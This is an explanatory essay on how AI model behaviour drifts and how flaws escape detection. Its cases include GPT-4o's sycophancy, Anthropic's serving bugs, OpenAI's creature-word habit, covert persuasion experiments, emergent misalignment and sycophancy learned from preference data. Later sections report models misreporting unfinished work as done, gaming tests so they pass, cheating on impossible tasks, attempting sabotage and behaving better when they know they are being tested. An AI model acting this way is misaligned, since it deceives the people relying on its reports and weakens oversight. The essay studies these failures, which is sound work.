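On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it expected to be fairly subtle and didn't actively announce. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback, and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what changed in training.

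OpenAI had combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings count for 10% of the total, the frank answer wins 0.77 to 0.63. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer wins 0.72 to 0.68, even though each signal's scores are the same as before. OpenAI gave no figures and called its explanation an early assessment, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

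Before the release, OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI gave the encouraging results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the new version.

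By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a company gives its model, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI thanked "everyone who's spoken up". The programmer Simon Willison reported on 30 April that several journalists had already been in touch about the story (Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*).

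Users liked the update in the trial but objected to it a few days later, perhaps because only a small share of them disliked it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so if one in 10,000 had complained, there would have been 50,000 complaints, even if the average rating had gone up. Users may also tire of flattery over many conversations, which a thumbs-up on a single answer doesn't measure.

OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, and to hold back a model over concerns about its behaviour even when user trials look good. That seems sensible, but it will be hard to judge which concerns justify holding a model back. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had felt something was off about updates that turned out to be fine. If they often had, their unease about this one was weaker evidence than it looks in hindsight.

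### When the software around the model fails

Anthropic has published accounts of two periods in which Claude's answers got worse without any new training. The first was in August and September 2025. The second, in March and April 2026, mainly affected Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

| What changed | What users might notice | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Worse answers, often for a whole conversation | 5 August to 4 September 2025 |
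| A misconfigured server sometimes favoured words that should be rare | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code | 25 August to 2 September 2025 |
| A compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable next word | A prompt that worked once and then failed | 26 August to 5 September 2025 for Haiku 3.5 |
| Claude Code began to reason less by default | A tool that seemed less intelligent | 4 March to 7 April 2026 |
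| A bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices | 26 March to 10 April 2026 |
| A new instruction told Claude to keep its text short | Slightly worse code | 16 to 20 April 2026 |

The routing error at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests (McAllister, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, 2025). On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers accidentally sent many more of them to the wrong place. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of requests, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also reports. Anthropic's incident page at the time, *Model output quality* (2025), gave users no figure beyond "a small percentage" and said that the impact had increased.

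An error that affects a small percentage of requests can still reach many users. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. If 0.8% of messages were misrouted at random, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted (1 − 0.992⁴⁵). In reality the errors were clustered, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so one user could have repeated problems while a colleague saw nothing wrong.

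Anthropic's evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", according to a passage Willison (2025) quotes in *Anthropic*. This was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so it can make one and still pass a test that scores only the final result. The company also hadn't been continuously testing quality on the systems that serve customers, and a test that never passes through the faulty routing can't detect it. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change.

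InfoQ quotes a critic, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests for the compiler bug and by Anthropic's plan to rely more on evaluations instead. Hearn has a point, because the most probable next word is calculated, so a program can check it. But this bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. A workaround from December 2024 had also hidden the bug until engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the underlying problem.

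The 2026 problems got past more checks. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by the company's own staff. Many employees were not using the public build, and an unrelated change to the display suppressed the bug in most sessions. Several weeks of testing found no problem with the instruction to write less. A 3% drop appeared in one evaluation only when Anthropic ran a broader set.

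Anthropic reduced the reasoning deliberately. Its tests had shown that this made Claude slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, and a message in the product explained the change. Users disliked the trade-off, and Anthropic reversed the change after about a month. Willison (2026) correctly noted that the models themselves did not cause any of the three problems. But someone using Claude Code gets the model together with its settings and instructions, and can't easily tell which of them has changed.

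### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

Training can also create a habit that grows over several versions of a model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI investigated its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the investigation. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company wasn't especially alarmed. OpenAI doesn't say how common the words were, but a rise of 175% could mean an increase from one answer in 10,000 to fewer than three, which no single user would notice.

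A few months later, GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more. This time OpenAI traced many of the mentions to "Nerdy", a personality that users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style turned out to favour creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, it tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. Shapira and colleagues' work on RLHF predicts that the model would then use these words more, since training makes a trait more common when it goes along with higher rewards.

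That doesn't explain why goblins also turned up for people who had never chosen Nerdy. OpenAI found that as mentions grew in training samples with the Nerdy prompt, they grew by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. The habit had apparently carried over. Developers also reuse a model's answers as examples for further training, so a goblin in one model's answer can teach the next model to write about goblins. GPT-5.5's training examples contained many of them, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

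OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even without Nerdy. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding agent to suppress these mentions.

Mentions of goblins are unlikely to do much harm, but it's worrying that the search took so long when the symptom was a word any program can count. A tendency to leave out inconvenient details could spread through reused answers in the same way, and there would be no word to search for. Developers also don't always find a cause. When Anthropic investigated biased reasoning that Claude Mythos 5 had shown in an incident, it found no single root cause in training, and its audits before release hadn't indicated a problem that severe.

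### How many comparisons does it take?

A developer who suspects that a new version is worse can show people answers from both versions and ask which is better. If the versions are equally good, the new one should lose about half the time. The number of comparisons needed to detect a real decline is roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² ÷ 4d²

Here d is how far the new version's loss rate is from 50%. Setting z₁ = 1.96 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally good (5% significance), and setting z₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real decline (80% power).

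Suppose the new version is worse in 52% of comparisons, so d is 0.02. The developer needs 7.84 ÷ 0.0016, or about 4,900 comparisons.

This assumes that the raters always recognise the better answer. If they pick it only 65% of the time, the new version visibly loses when it is worse and they get it right, or when it is better and they get it wrong:

0.52 × 0.65 + 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.506

The visible loss rate is now 50.6% and d is only 0.006. Because the formula squares d, the number of comparisons rises to about 54,000. At two minutes each, that would take one person about a year of full-time work.

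The same formula shows why an intermittent fault is easy to miss. If a fault ruins 0.8% of answers and leaves the others as good as before, the faulty version loses 50.4% of comparisons, and perfect raters would need 122,500 comparisons to be reasonably sure of noticing. If it ruins 16% of answers, they would need about 300. Anthropic's routing error misrouted answers at these two rates, but not every misrouted answer was ruined, so the number of comparisons needed in practice would be higher.

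Tests with right answers also need large samples. If Anthropic's 3% drop meant that Claude's pass rate on coding tasks fell from 80% to 77%, detecting it would take about 2,900 tasks for each version, or fewer if both versions attempted the same tasks.

A company with hundreds of millions of users can collect 54,000 comparisons, but more data wouldn't necessarily have helped OpenAI in April 2025, because its problem was probably bias rather than noise. If raters liked flattery so much that they picked the truly better answer only 45% of the time, a version that was worse in 52% of comparisons would lose just 49.8% of them (0.52 × 0.45 + 0.48 × 0.55). It would look very slightly better than the old one, even after millions of comparisons.

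### Why complaints are hard to use as evidence

In several of these cases, users noticed the problem before the company's tests detected it. They objected to GPT-4o's flattery within days and reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent soon after Anthropic reduced its reasoning. But people also complain when nothing is broken, so complaints alone don't reliably show that a model has declined.

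Some users who report a decline are just unlucky. Imagine that a million people each ask a model 20 questions in a week, and it gives a bad answer 5% of the time. The average person will get one bad answer, but about 2,600 people will get five or more, and many of them will reasonably think the model has got worse. If they post about it on the same forum, it will look like a crisis. Anthropic says the first reports about Claude Code in March 2026 were hard to distinguish from this normal variation.

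People also get attached to a model, so their complaints about its replacement can't show a decline by themselves. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reports that fans of GPT-5.6 called its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior, and that one described the change as "painful". They may have been right about the things they cared about, but a new model with a different manner would upset some people even if its answers were better.

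Complaints are also of little help in finding the cause. In 2025 three faults at Anthropic affected different models on different dates, with different symptoms, and users' reports seemed to contradict each other. In 2026 the company also had to answer questions about its motives, since users who see worse answers can't tell whether the cause is a bug or an attempt to save money. It told Fortune (2026) that computing power was limited across the industry, but that the Claude Code problems had "specific technical causes", and it rejected the suggestion that it hadn't been open about them.

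Complaints are much more useful when they come with records. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 tool calls (actions such as opening or editing a file), and published the results on GitHub. According to InfoQ (2026), Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching the code first to editing it first, and that its reasoning had become measurably shallower. Anthropic did not confirm every one of Laurenzo's claims in its account, but the symptoms match closely. It credited users who had sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples with finding the problems.

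Laurenzo could do this because a coding agent logs every action it takes. Someone who asks a chatbot about their marriage may still have the old conversations, but there is little in them to count. They also can't ask the old version the same question again once the company has withdrawn it.

### What slower or smaller drift would look like

Somebody noticed each of these cases, and most had a feature that helped, such as a sudden start, a strange character or a conspicuous word. A decline without such a feature would be harder to find in the same data.

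A decline can escape notice if it affects only a small part of what a model does. Suppose a new version gives worse advice about grief, losing 60% of comparisons with the old version on that subject, but is as good as before on everything else. If 1% of requests are about grief, it loses 50.1% of comparisons overall. Detecting that in a random sample of requests would take nearly two million comparisons, while a test on grief alone would take about 200. But somebody has to think of testing grief, just as somebody at OpenAI had to think of counting goblins.

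A decline can also escape notice when it is spread over several updates. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year. If each of five updates lost 51% of comparisons with the version before it, detecting the decline from any one update would take 19,600 comparisons. But if the losses add up as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the fifth update would lose about 55% of comparisons with the original, and about 800 comparisons would be enough to detect the total decline.

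Developers can catch slow drift far more easily if they keep an old version and compare each new one with it, not just with its immediate predecessor. But raters still have to recognise the decline. If each update accepts users' assumptions a little more readily, and raters find that pleasant, then after five updates they will judge the model to be much better than the original.

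## Can a hidden bias pass through text that looks acceptable?

A writing assistant can suggest arguments for only one side even when every sentence it suggests is fluent, reasonable and true. A user who judges the sentences one at a time has no reason to reject any of them, and may not notice which arguments never came up. Developers have a similar problem when they review training examples, because each example can look harmless while a model trained on all of them learns something nobody wanted.

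### Writing with a slanted assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant based on GPT-3, which offered to continue their text whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue to one group that social media is good for society and to the other that it is bad.

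People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue in a given sentence that social media is good. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Convenience explains part of this, since the assistant had the largest effect on people who finished quickly. But participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and the effect persisted among those who spent four to six minutes on a five-sentence post.

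Their opinions shifted too. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The shifts were small, at 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, but the whole task took about six minutes.

Few participants objected to the slant. Only 10% said the assistant's suggestions weren't "balanced and reasonable" when the suggestions supported their own view, compared with 30% when the suggestions contradicted it. These figures may understate how many people noticed the slant, because the question combined the two qualities and a suggestion can be reasonable without being balanced. Still, if people mostly notice a slant they disagree with, a model that leans the same way as most of its users will draw few complaints.

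*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two further experiments by much of the same team, with 2,582 participants. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in schools. According to Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, those with a slanted assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. Another group, who read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, shifted less.

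Attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggested words. This suggests that declining the suggestions gives little protection. But these users weren't a random sample, so the result doesn't measure exactly how much seeing a suggestion shifts attitudes on its own.

In the second experiment, the researchers measured people's opinions weeks in advance, then had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who had AI help again moved towards the assistant's position, while the control group's did not change. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others afterwards, but neither made a difference. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that roughly three-quarters of the people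 who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people who write with AI shift from recalling their own ideas to evaluating and elaborating on the ones it presents. This may explain why warnings about biased suggestions fail, since a warning doesn't supply the ideas the writer would otherwise have had. Mor Naaman, who worked on both sets of experiments, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI.

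Awareness of bias may help more when a chatbot argues openly. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of economic misconceptions when they perceived it as politically biased. Specific corrections can also work. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, later corrections reversed the effect of a chatbot that had promoted a conspiracy theory. But somebody must first identify what was wrong, which is difficult when each suggestion was defensible and the flaw was in which suggestions were chosen.

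The writing experiments used much cruder slants than a commercial assistant is likely to have. In the 2023 study, 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported its assigned side. Both studies measured opinions soon after the task, so they can't show whether the change lasts or whether the effects of a milder slant would add up over months of use.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

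Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion over a longer period. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks of normal use, they secretly instructed the chatbot, for 1,422 of the voters, to argue against the person's view on universal basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The others kept the normal chatbot, but 632 of them were due to have one conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

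Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 shift from one open conversation. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert arguments would have shifted support by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point estimate has a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7, so the covert arguments might not have changed the result at all.

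One reason is that the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers responded to low exposure by adding economic news and suggested topics to the platform.

Rarity can't be the whole explanation. Among people who received the argument because of the secret instruction, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings received over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. The covert mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

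A smaller test by Velez and colleagues helps reconcile these results with the writing experiments. During the first four weeks, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed either to present it favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, close to the 2023 figures on the same subject, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

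| What the AI did | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Suggested one-sided sentences while people wrote about social media | 0.19 to 0.22 |
| Favoured social media in a conversation people were paid to have about it | 0.17 |
| Slipped in arguments about basic income for eight weeks | 0.03 |
| Argued openly about basic income in one conversation | 0.36 |

The studies used different questions, so the rows are only roughly comparable. But they suggest that a hidden slant has the most effect when the user has a reason to engage with the subject, such as when asking for help with a letter to a school board about testing rather than with a packing list.

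Participants noticed the covert persuasion slightly. They rated the chatbot about 0.12 points more biased on a five-point scale than the control group did, and were a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial cost that would discourage a company from doing the same. But the cost looks small, because the covert group trusted the chatbot about as much as the other groups did and sent it about as many messages.

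Approval might also favour covert persuasion over open persuasion. The researchers took 437 messages that had led to a reply with a covert mention of basic income, generated an openly persuasive reply to each, and scored both sets of replies with a public reward model. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher on average. A developer who trained on such scores would tend to first remove the persuasion that users can see. The test didn't include neutral replies, so it doesn't show that training on approval would create a slant where there was none.

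Knowing that they are talking to an AI doesn't seem to protect people either. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) describes studies of people discussing matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less and were more persuaded, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade it.

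Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI beats expert human persuaders in studies, but that there is no evidence of comparable real-world effects. The eight-week experiment gives a good reason for that gap. The lack of real-world evidence is less reassuring about unintended slants, because there is no campaign to look for and most users may think the text is balanced.

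### When unusual taste goes into the training data

Hidden instructions produced the slant in all of these experiments. Training can also bias a model, even when the training examples don't resemble the resulting behaviour. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when training on a narrow set of examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case, in which GPT-4o learned to write deliberately insecure code and then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

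Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on examples that nobody could mark as wrong, whereas a security expert could have rejected the insecure code used in the original research. In each example, a user asks an open-ended question about taste, such as in music or architecture, and the model names something most people dislike. These answers harm nobody and disobey no instruction. After this training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers an average of 15.9% of the time on the questions from that research.

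Woodruff also trained the model on popular preferences, expressed in the same contexts and with the same force, and this produced notably less misalignment. Unpopular tastes still caused misalignment when the model expressed them mildly and explained them at length. The results also held for a second model, Qwen2.5-32B. So the misalignment seems to come from which tastes the model expresses, rather than from expressing tastes at all.

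It's less clear that unpopularity itself is responsible. The experiment began with the observation that already misaligned models tended to like unpopular things. Woodruff selected some of those preferences and had Claude Sonnet 4 generate more, so the final set wasn't a random sample of minority tastes. One commenter asked what would happen if the model praised funeral doom on a forum for doom metal fans, where that would be normal. If the misalignment disappeared, the model would probably have been learning to be provocative, not to have unusual taste.

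Another commenter wondered whether the model had become malicious or had just learned to say unpopular things, since many malicious statements are unpopular. A third replied that the standard questions include requests for advice, where objectively harmful answers count as misaligned. Dangerous advice is just as bad for a user who follows it whether the model is malicious or contrarian, but the difference matters to developers trying to predict what else the model will do.

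*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) partly explains why such behaviour spreads. The researchers got a model to misbehave only on the subject of its training examples by adding an extra penalty during training. But general misalignment fits the examples better and is more stable, so ordinary training tends to reach it first.

Screening the examples one by one may therefore miss the problem. In another experiment, Owain Evans and colleagues added 90 innocuous biographical facts, such as a person's favourite soup or composer, to a model's training data. The model inferred that the facts described Adolf Hitler and began to identify as him. According to Qureshi, who interviewed Evans, the data would have passed even a very thorough safety audit. In an Anthropic stress test published in October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues found that harmful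 training data can pass safety screening, mostly as fiction and role-play.

Misbehaviour can also occur in strictly checked work. Evans told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic trained a model in a setting where it learned to cheat on coding tasks. The model went on to misbehave in ways well beyond cheating, and it attempted sabotage when Anthropic used it for safety research on a real codebase.

These experiments don't closely resemble ordinary deployment. Researchers chose the data because they suspected it would cause trouble, and a company has no obvious reason to train a model specifically on disliked music and ugly buildings. Wang and colleagues found the effect under a range of conditions, including in reasoning models, so it isn't limited to small or old systems, but their results don't show how often it happens by accident.

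The flaw also becomes easier to find when it spreads from taste to conduct. Few people would object to a model's odd taste in architecture, but Wang and colleagues describe the answers of misaligned models as "stereotypically malicious". If 15.9% of answers to test questions are misaligned, someone who asks ten of the questions has about an 82% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer (1 − 0.841¹⁰). A user who only asks for slogans might see none. When work is accepted loosely, a bias is worse if it spreads through harmless-looking data and still looks harmless in the trained model.

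### Sycophancy from neutral-looking data

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a similar effect in a real model, where nobody had planted the bias. They studied OLMo 3, whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions. To measure sycophancy, they asked 1,000 factual questions that the model answers correctly, then challenged each answer with replies such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The version with seven billion parameters gave up correct answers 12% of the time before one stage of training and 32% after.

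That stage used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. For nearly half of OLMo's pairs, the developers used a large model, Qwen3-32B, for the better answer and a tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B, for the worse one, without asking anyone to compare them. The large model usually writes better answers, but it also gives in to challenges 22.5 times as often.

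Training therefore pushed OLMo towards the large model and away from the tiny one, apparently including in ways that the answers themselves didn't show. Blank and colleagues predicted the resulting sycophancy from

ln(s₁ ÷ s₂)

where s₁ is the sycophancy rate of the model that wrote the preferred answers and s₂ is the rate of the model that wrote the rejected ones. The value is zero if the two are equally sycophantic, and about 3.1 for OLMo's pair. Across 15 newly trained models with different pairs of teachers, it accounted for about three-quarters of the variation.

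The most convincing control used the same answers with the labels reversed. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35% with the original labels and 0.6% when the tiny model's answers were labelled as better. This shows that the effect came from which model's answers the training favoured. Reversing the labels isn't a practical remedy, since it would teach the model to prefer worse answers.

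A reader of the data would have found little to object to. Only 11 of the 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and the model never gave in. An AI judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of the preferred answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When exactly one answer in a pair accepted a false premise, it was the preferred one only 10.6% of the time. In Shapira and colleagues' account, sycophancy starts with data that rewards agreement, but this data slightly favoured answers that did not agree with the user. A penalty on agreement would have applied to very few of the preferred answers.

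The researchers tried two more sophisticated filters. One compares the direction in which training shifted the model's internal activity with the direction in which each pair pushes it. In earlier work, removing the 30,000 pairs this filter ranked as most suspicious reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%. Here, removing 60,000 pairs didn't reduce sycophancy.

The other filter looks for pairs that favour the answers a model would give if instructed to be sycophantic. Removing the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs didn't help either, and training on those pairs alone made models at most slightly more sycophantic than training on 25,000 random ones. The cause seems to have been spread thinly across the data, because about 75,000 random pairs, less than 30% of the dataset, were enough to produce the full effect.

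Changing where the answers came from worked better. In the other main part of OLMo's data, the answers came from 23 models, and GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse ones. Training on that part alone caused less than half of the increase in sycophancy. Blank and colleagues recommend this approach, or choosing pairs of models that are about equally sycophantic. Six related training methods had the same problem as DPO, while simply imitating the preferred answers raised sycophancy much less.

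The team trained only models with seven or eight billion parameters, so larger commercial models may behave differently. It also measured only whether models abandon correct answers to multiple-choice questions. It could detect the problem only because any change from a right answer to a wrong one was clearly a mistake. If a model reverses its advice to leave a job after a user challenges it, it may be giving in to pressure or responding to a good point, and researchers can't tell which from this test.

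## Do strict standards hide fewer flaws than loose ones?

Misbehaviour is easiest to find in work that has right answers, like the questions put to OLMo, so strictly checked work may account for more of the known AI flaws without containing more flaws. Fewer flaws probably stay hidden in such work, because failed tests and crashes eventually expose many of them, but the evidence is indirect.

A fair comparison needs three measurements for each kind of work: how often outputs are flawed, how often reviewers miss a flaw, and how long a missed flaw stays in use. For a team with a steady output, they combine like this:

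hidden flaws in use = outputs per month × share flawed × share of flaws missed × months a missed flaw lasts

Suppose the made-up team from earlier accepts 20 flawed pieces of code and 45 flawed summaries every month. If a bug lasts two months before someone fixes it and a wrong summary stays in use for two years, the team is relying on 40 flawed pieces of code and 1,080 flawed summaries at any one time. But people may throw most summaries away within a week, and a bug that no test covers can last for years, in which case the code would be worse. The formula also leaves out how much damage each flaw does, and one bug in a payment system can do more harm than a thousand bad summaries.

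No published study seems to measure the damage, what reviewers miss, and how long flaws last across different kinds of work. Laban and colleagues compared the damage to many kinds of document, including code, but used no human reviewers. Wen and colleagues measured what reviewers missed in both reading questions and programs, but they gave people less time for the reading questions and didn't measure how long a flaw would have lasted.

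Bowkis and colleagues argue that physicists have believed many false things, but that later experiments usually exposed the mistakes. They argue that this works less well in fields such as psychology, where it is hard to verify a hypothesis with much confidence. If AI work is similar, flaws should last longest where later events give little evidence of whether the work was right.

### How models behave when work is hard to check

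The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives a detailed account of such work in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), based mainly on using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models often oversold their work, skipped parts of it and reported it as finished. This happened mostly on tasks that were large, difficult, outside ordinary software engineering, or hard to check with a program.

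Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and try some variations, and it often left out substantial parts without saying so. In another case, a model wrote a set of questions that were supposed to take several steps to answer, but it included the answer to an intermediate step in the question. When Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, the model showed a neatly formatted sample and mentioned no problem, but it immediately pointed out the mistake when he asked whether there were any issues.

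Greenblatt suspects that training caused this by rewarding models for work that looked complete to whoever graded it. He thinks models are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it well, especially where the work is hard to check. He doesn't think they were deliberately sabotaging anything.

Some of Greenblatt's best examples come from software, though. A model ran a script to set up new computers, got error messages, but reported that the task was done. He discovered the failure when he tried to use the machines. In another case, he asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program handled several operations at once. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests passed without running the new code. Someone who accepted the work because the tests passed would have thought they were applying a strict standard.

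This is one person's experience, and Greenblatt says his way of using AI makes the problems more common and more visible. He gives models very hard tasks and often lets them run unsupervised for a long time. He expects much less of this behaviour when a programmer works closely with a model on typical tasks. He also can't always tell whether a model was cutting corners or wasn't capable enough. He can only describe the flaws he found, so his account can't show what share of all the flaws he missed.

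He estimated about a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. Those forecasts are for tasks about as hard to check as his own. He thought similar problems were very likely to persist in work where experts often disagree and no program can help. If he is right about both kinds of work, loosely judged work will look worse and worse by comparison, even as models improve overall.

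Other evidence suggests that models are weaker at work that is hard to check. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. It warned that progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

Epoch has also graded models on its employees' work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to a person. Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) graded six models by hand in November, including those two, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

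One of the failures in October would have been easy to miss. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but limited the length of their answers too tightly, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A manager who read only the conclusion would have been misled about the models' abilities.

But Epoch's staff caught the mistake. Their grades measure how often the work fell short of a professional standard, not how many flaws an ordinary user would miss. A low grade can even be reassuring if the reviewer would have rejected the work anyway. In Epoch's graphic design example, Fable 5.1 crammed so much information into a chart that anyone could see it was cluttered.

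METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found a similar difference between kinds of work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of checkable tasks models can complete, measured by the time a person would need, is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

METR also asked models to design evaluations for its researchers to use, but the staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at this kind of work. Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that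 the trend is hard to predict because METR used few tasks of this kind.

So models probably produce more flawed work where judgement matters, at least in research. It's less clear that this applies to everyday writing. A model that can't design a useful evaluation may still write a good wedding speech, and neither Epoch nor METR set out to compare research with slogans or personal advice.

### Cheating when there is a test

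Strict checks don't stop models from misbehaving, and sometimes give them something to cheat at. Researchers study this with impossible coding tasks, whose tests can't be passed without cheating. A model can either admit that it has failed or find a way around the tests.

Bowkis and colleagues cite figures that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time when nobody had told it not to, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task 29% of the time. The two figures measure different behaviour, so they don't show that one model is more honest than the other. Telling a model not to cheat may not be enough to stop it. Greenblatt notes that Claude Mythos Preview still cheated about 20% of the time on impossible tasks when clearly instructed not to.

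More recent models also take shortcuts. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested two Claude models in an environment designed to tempt them into cheating:

| Model | Took the shortcut | After reading that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheated less, but its behaviour depended far more on whether it had been told about the test. Low cheating rates in tests may therefore understate cheating in ordinary use. The result comes from a single environment, and peralice calls the research very tentative. On a wider, unfinished benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%.

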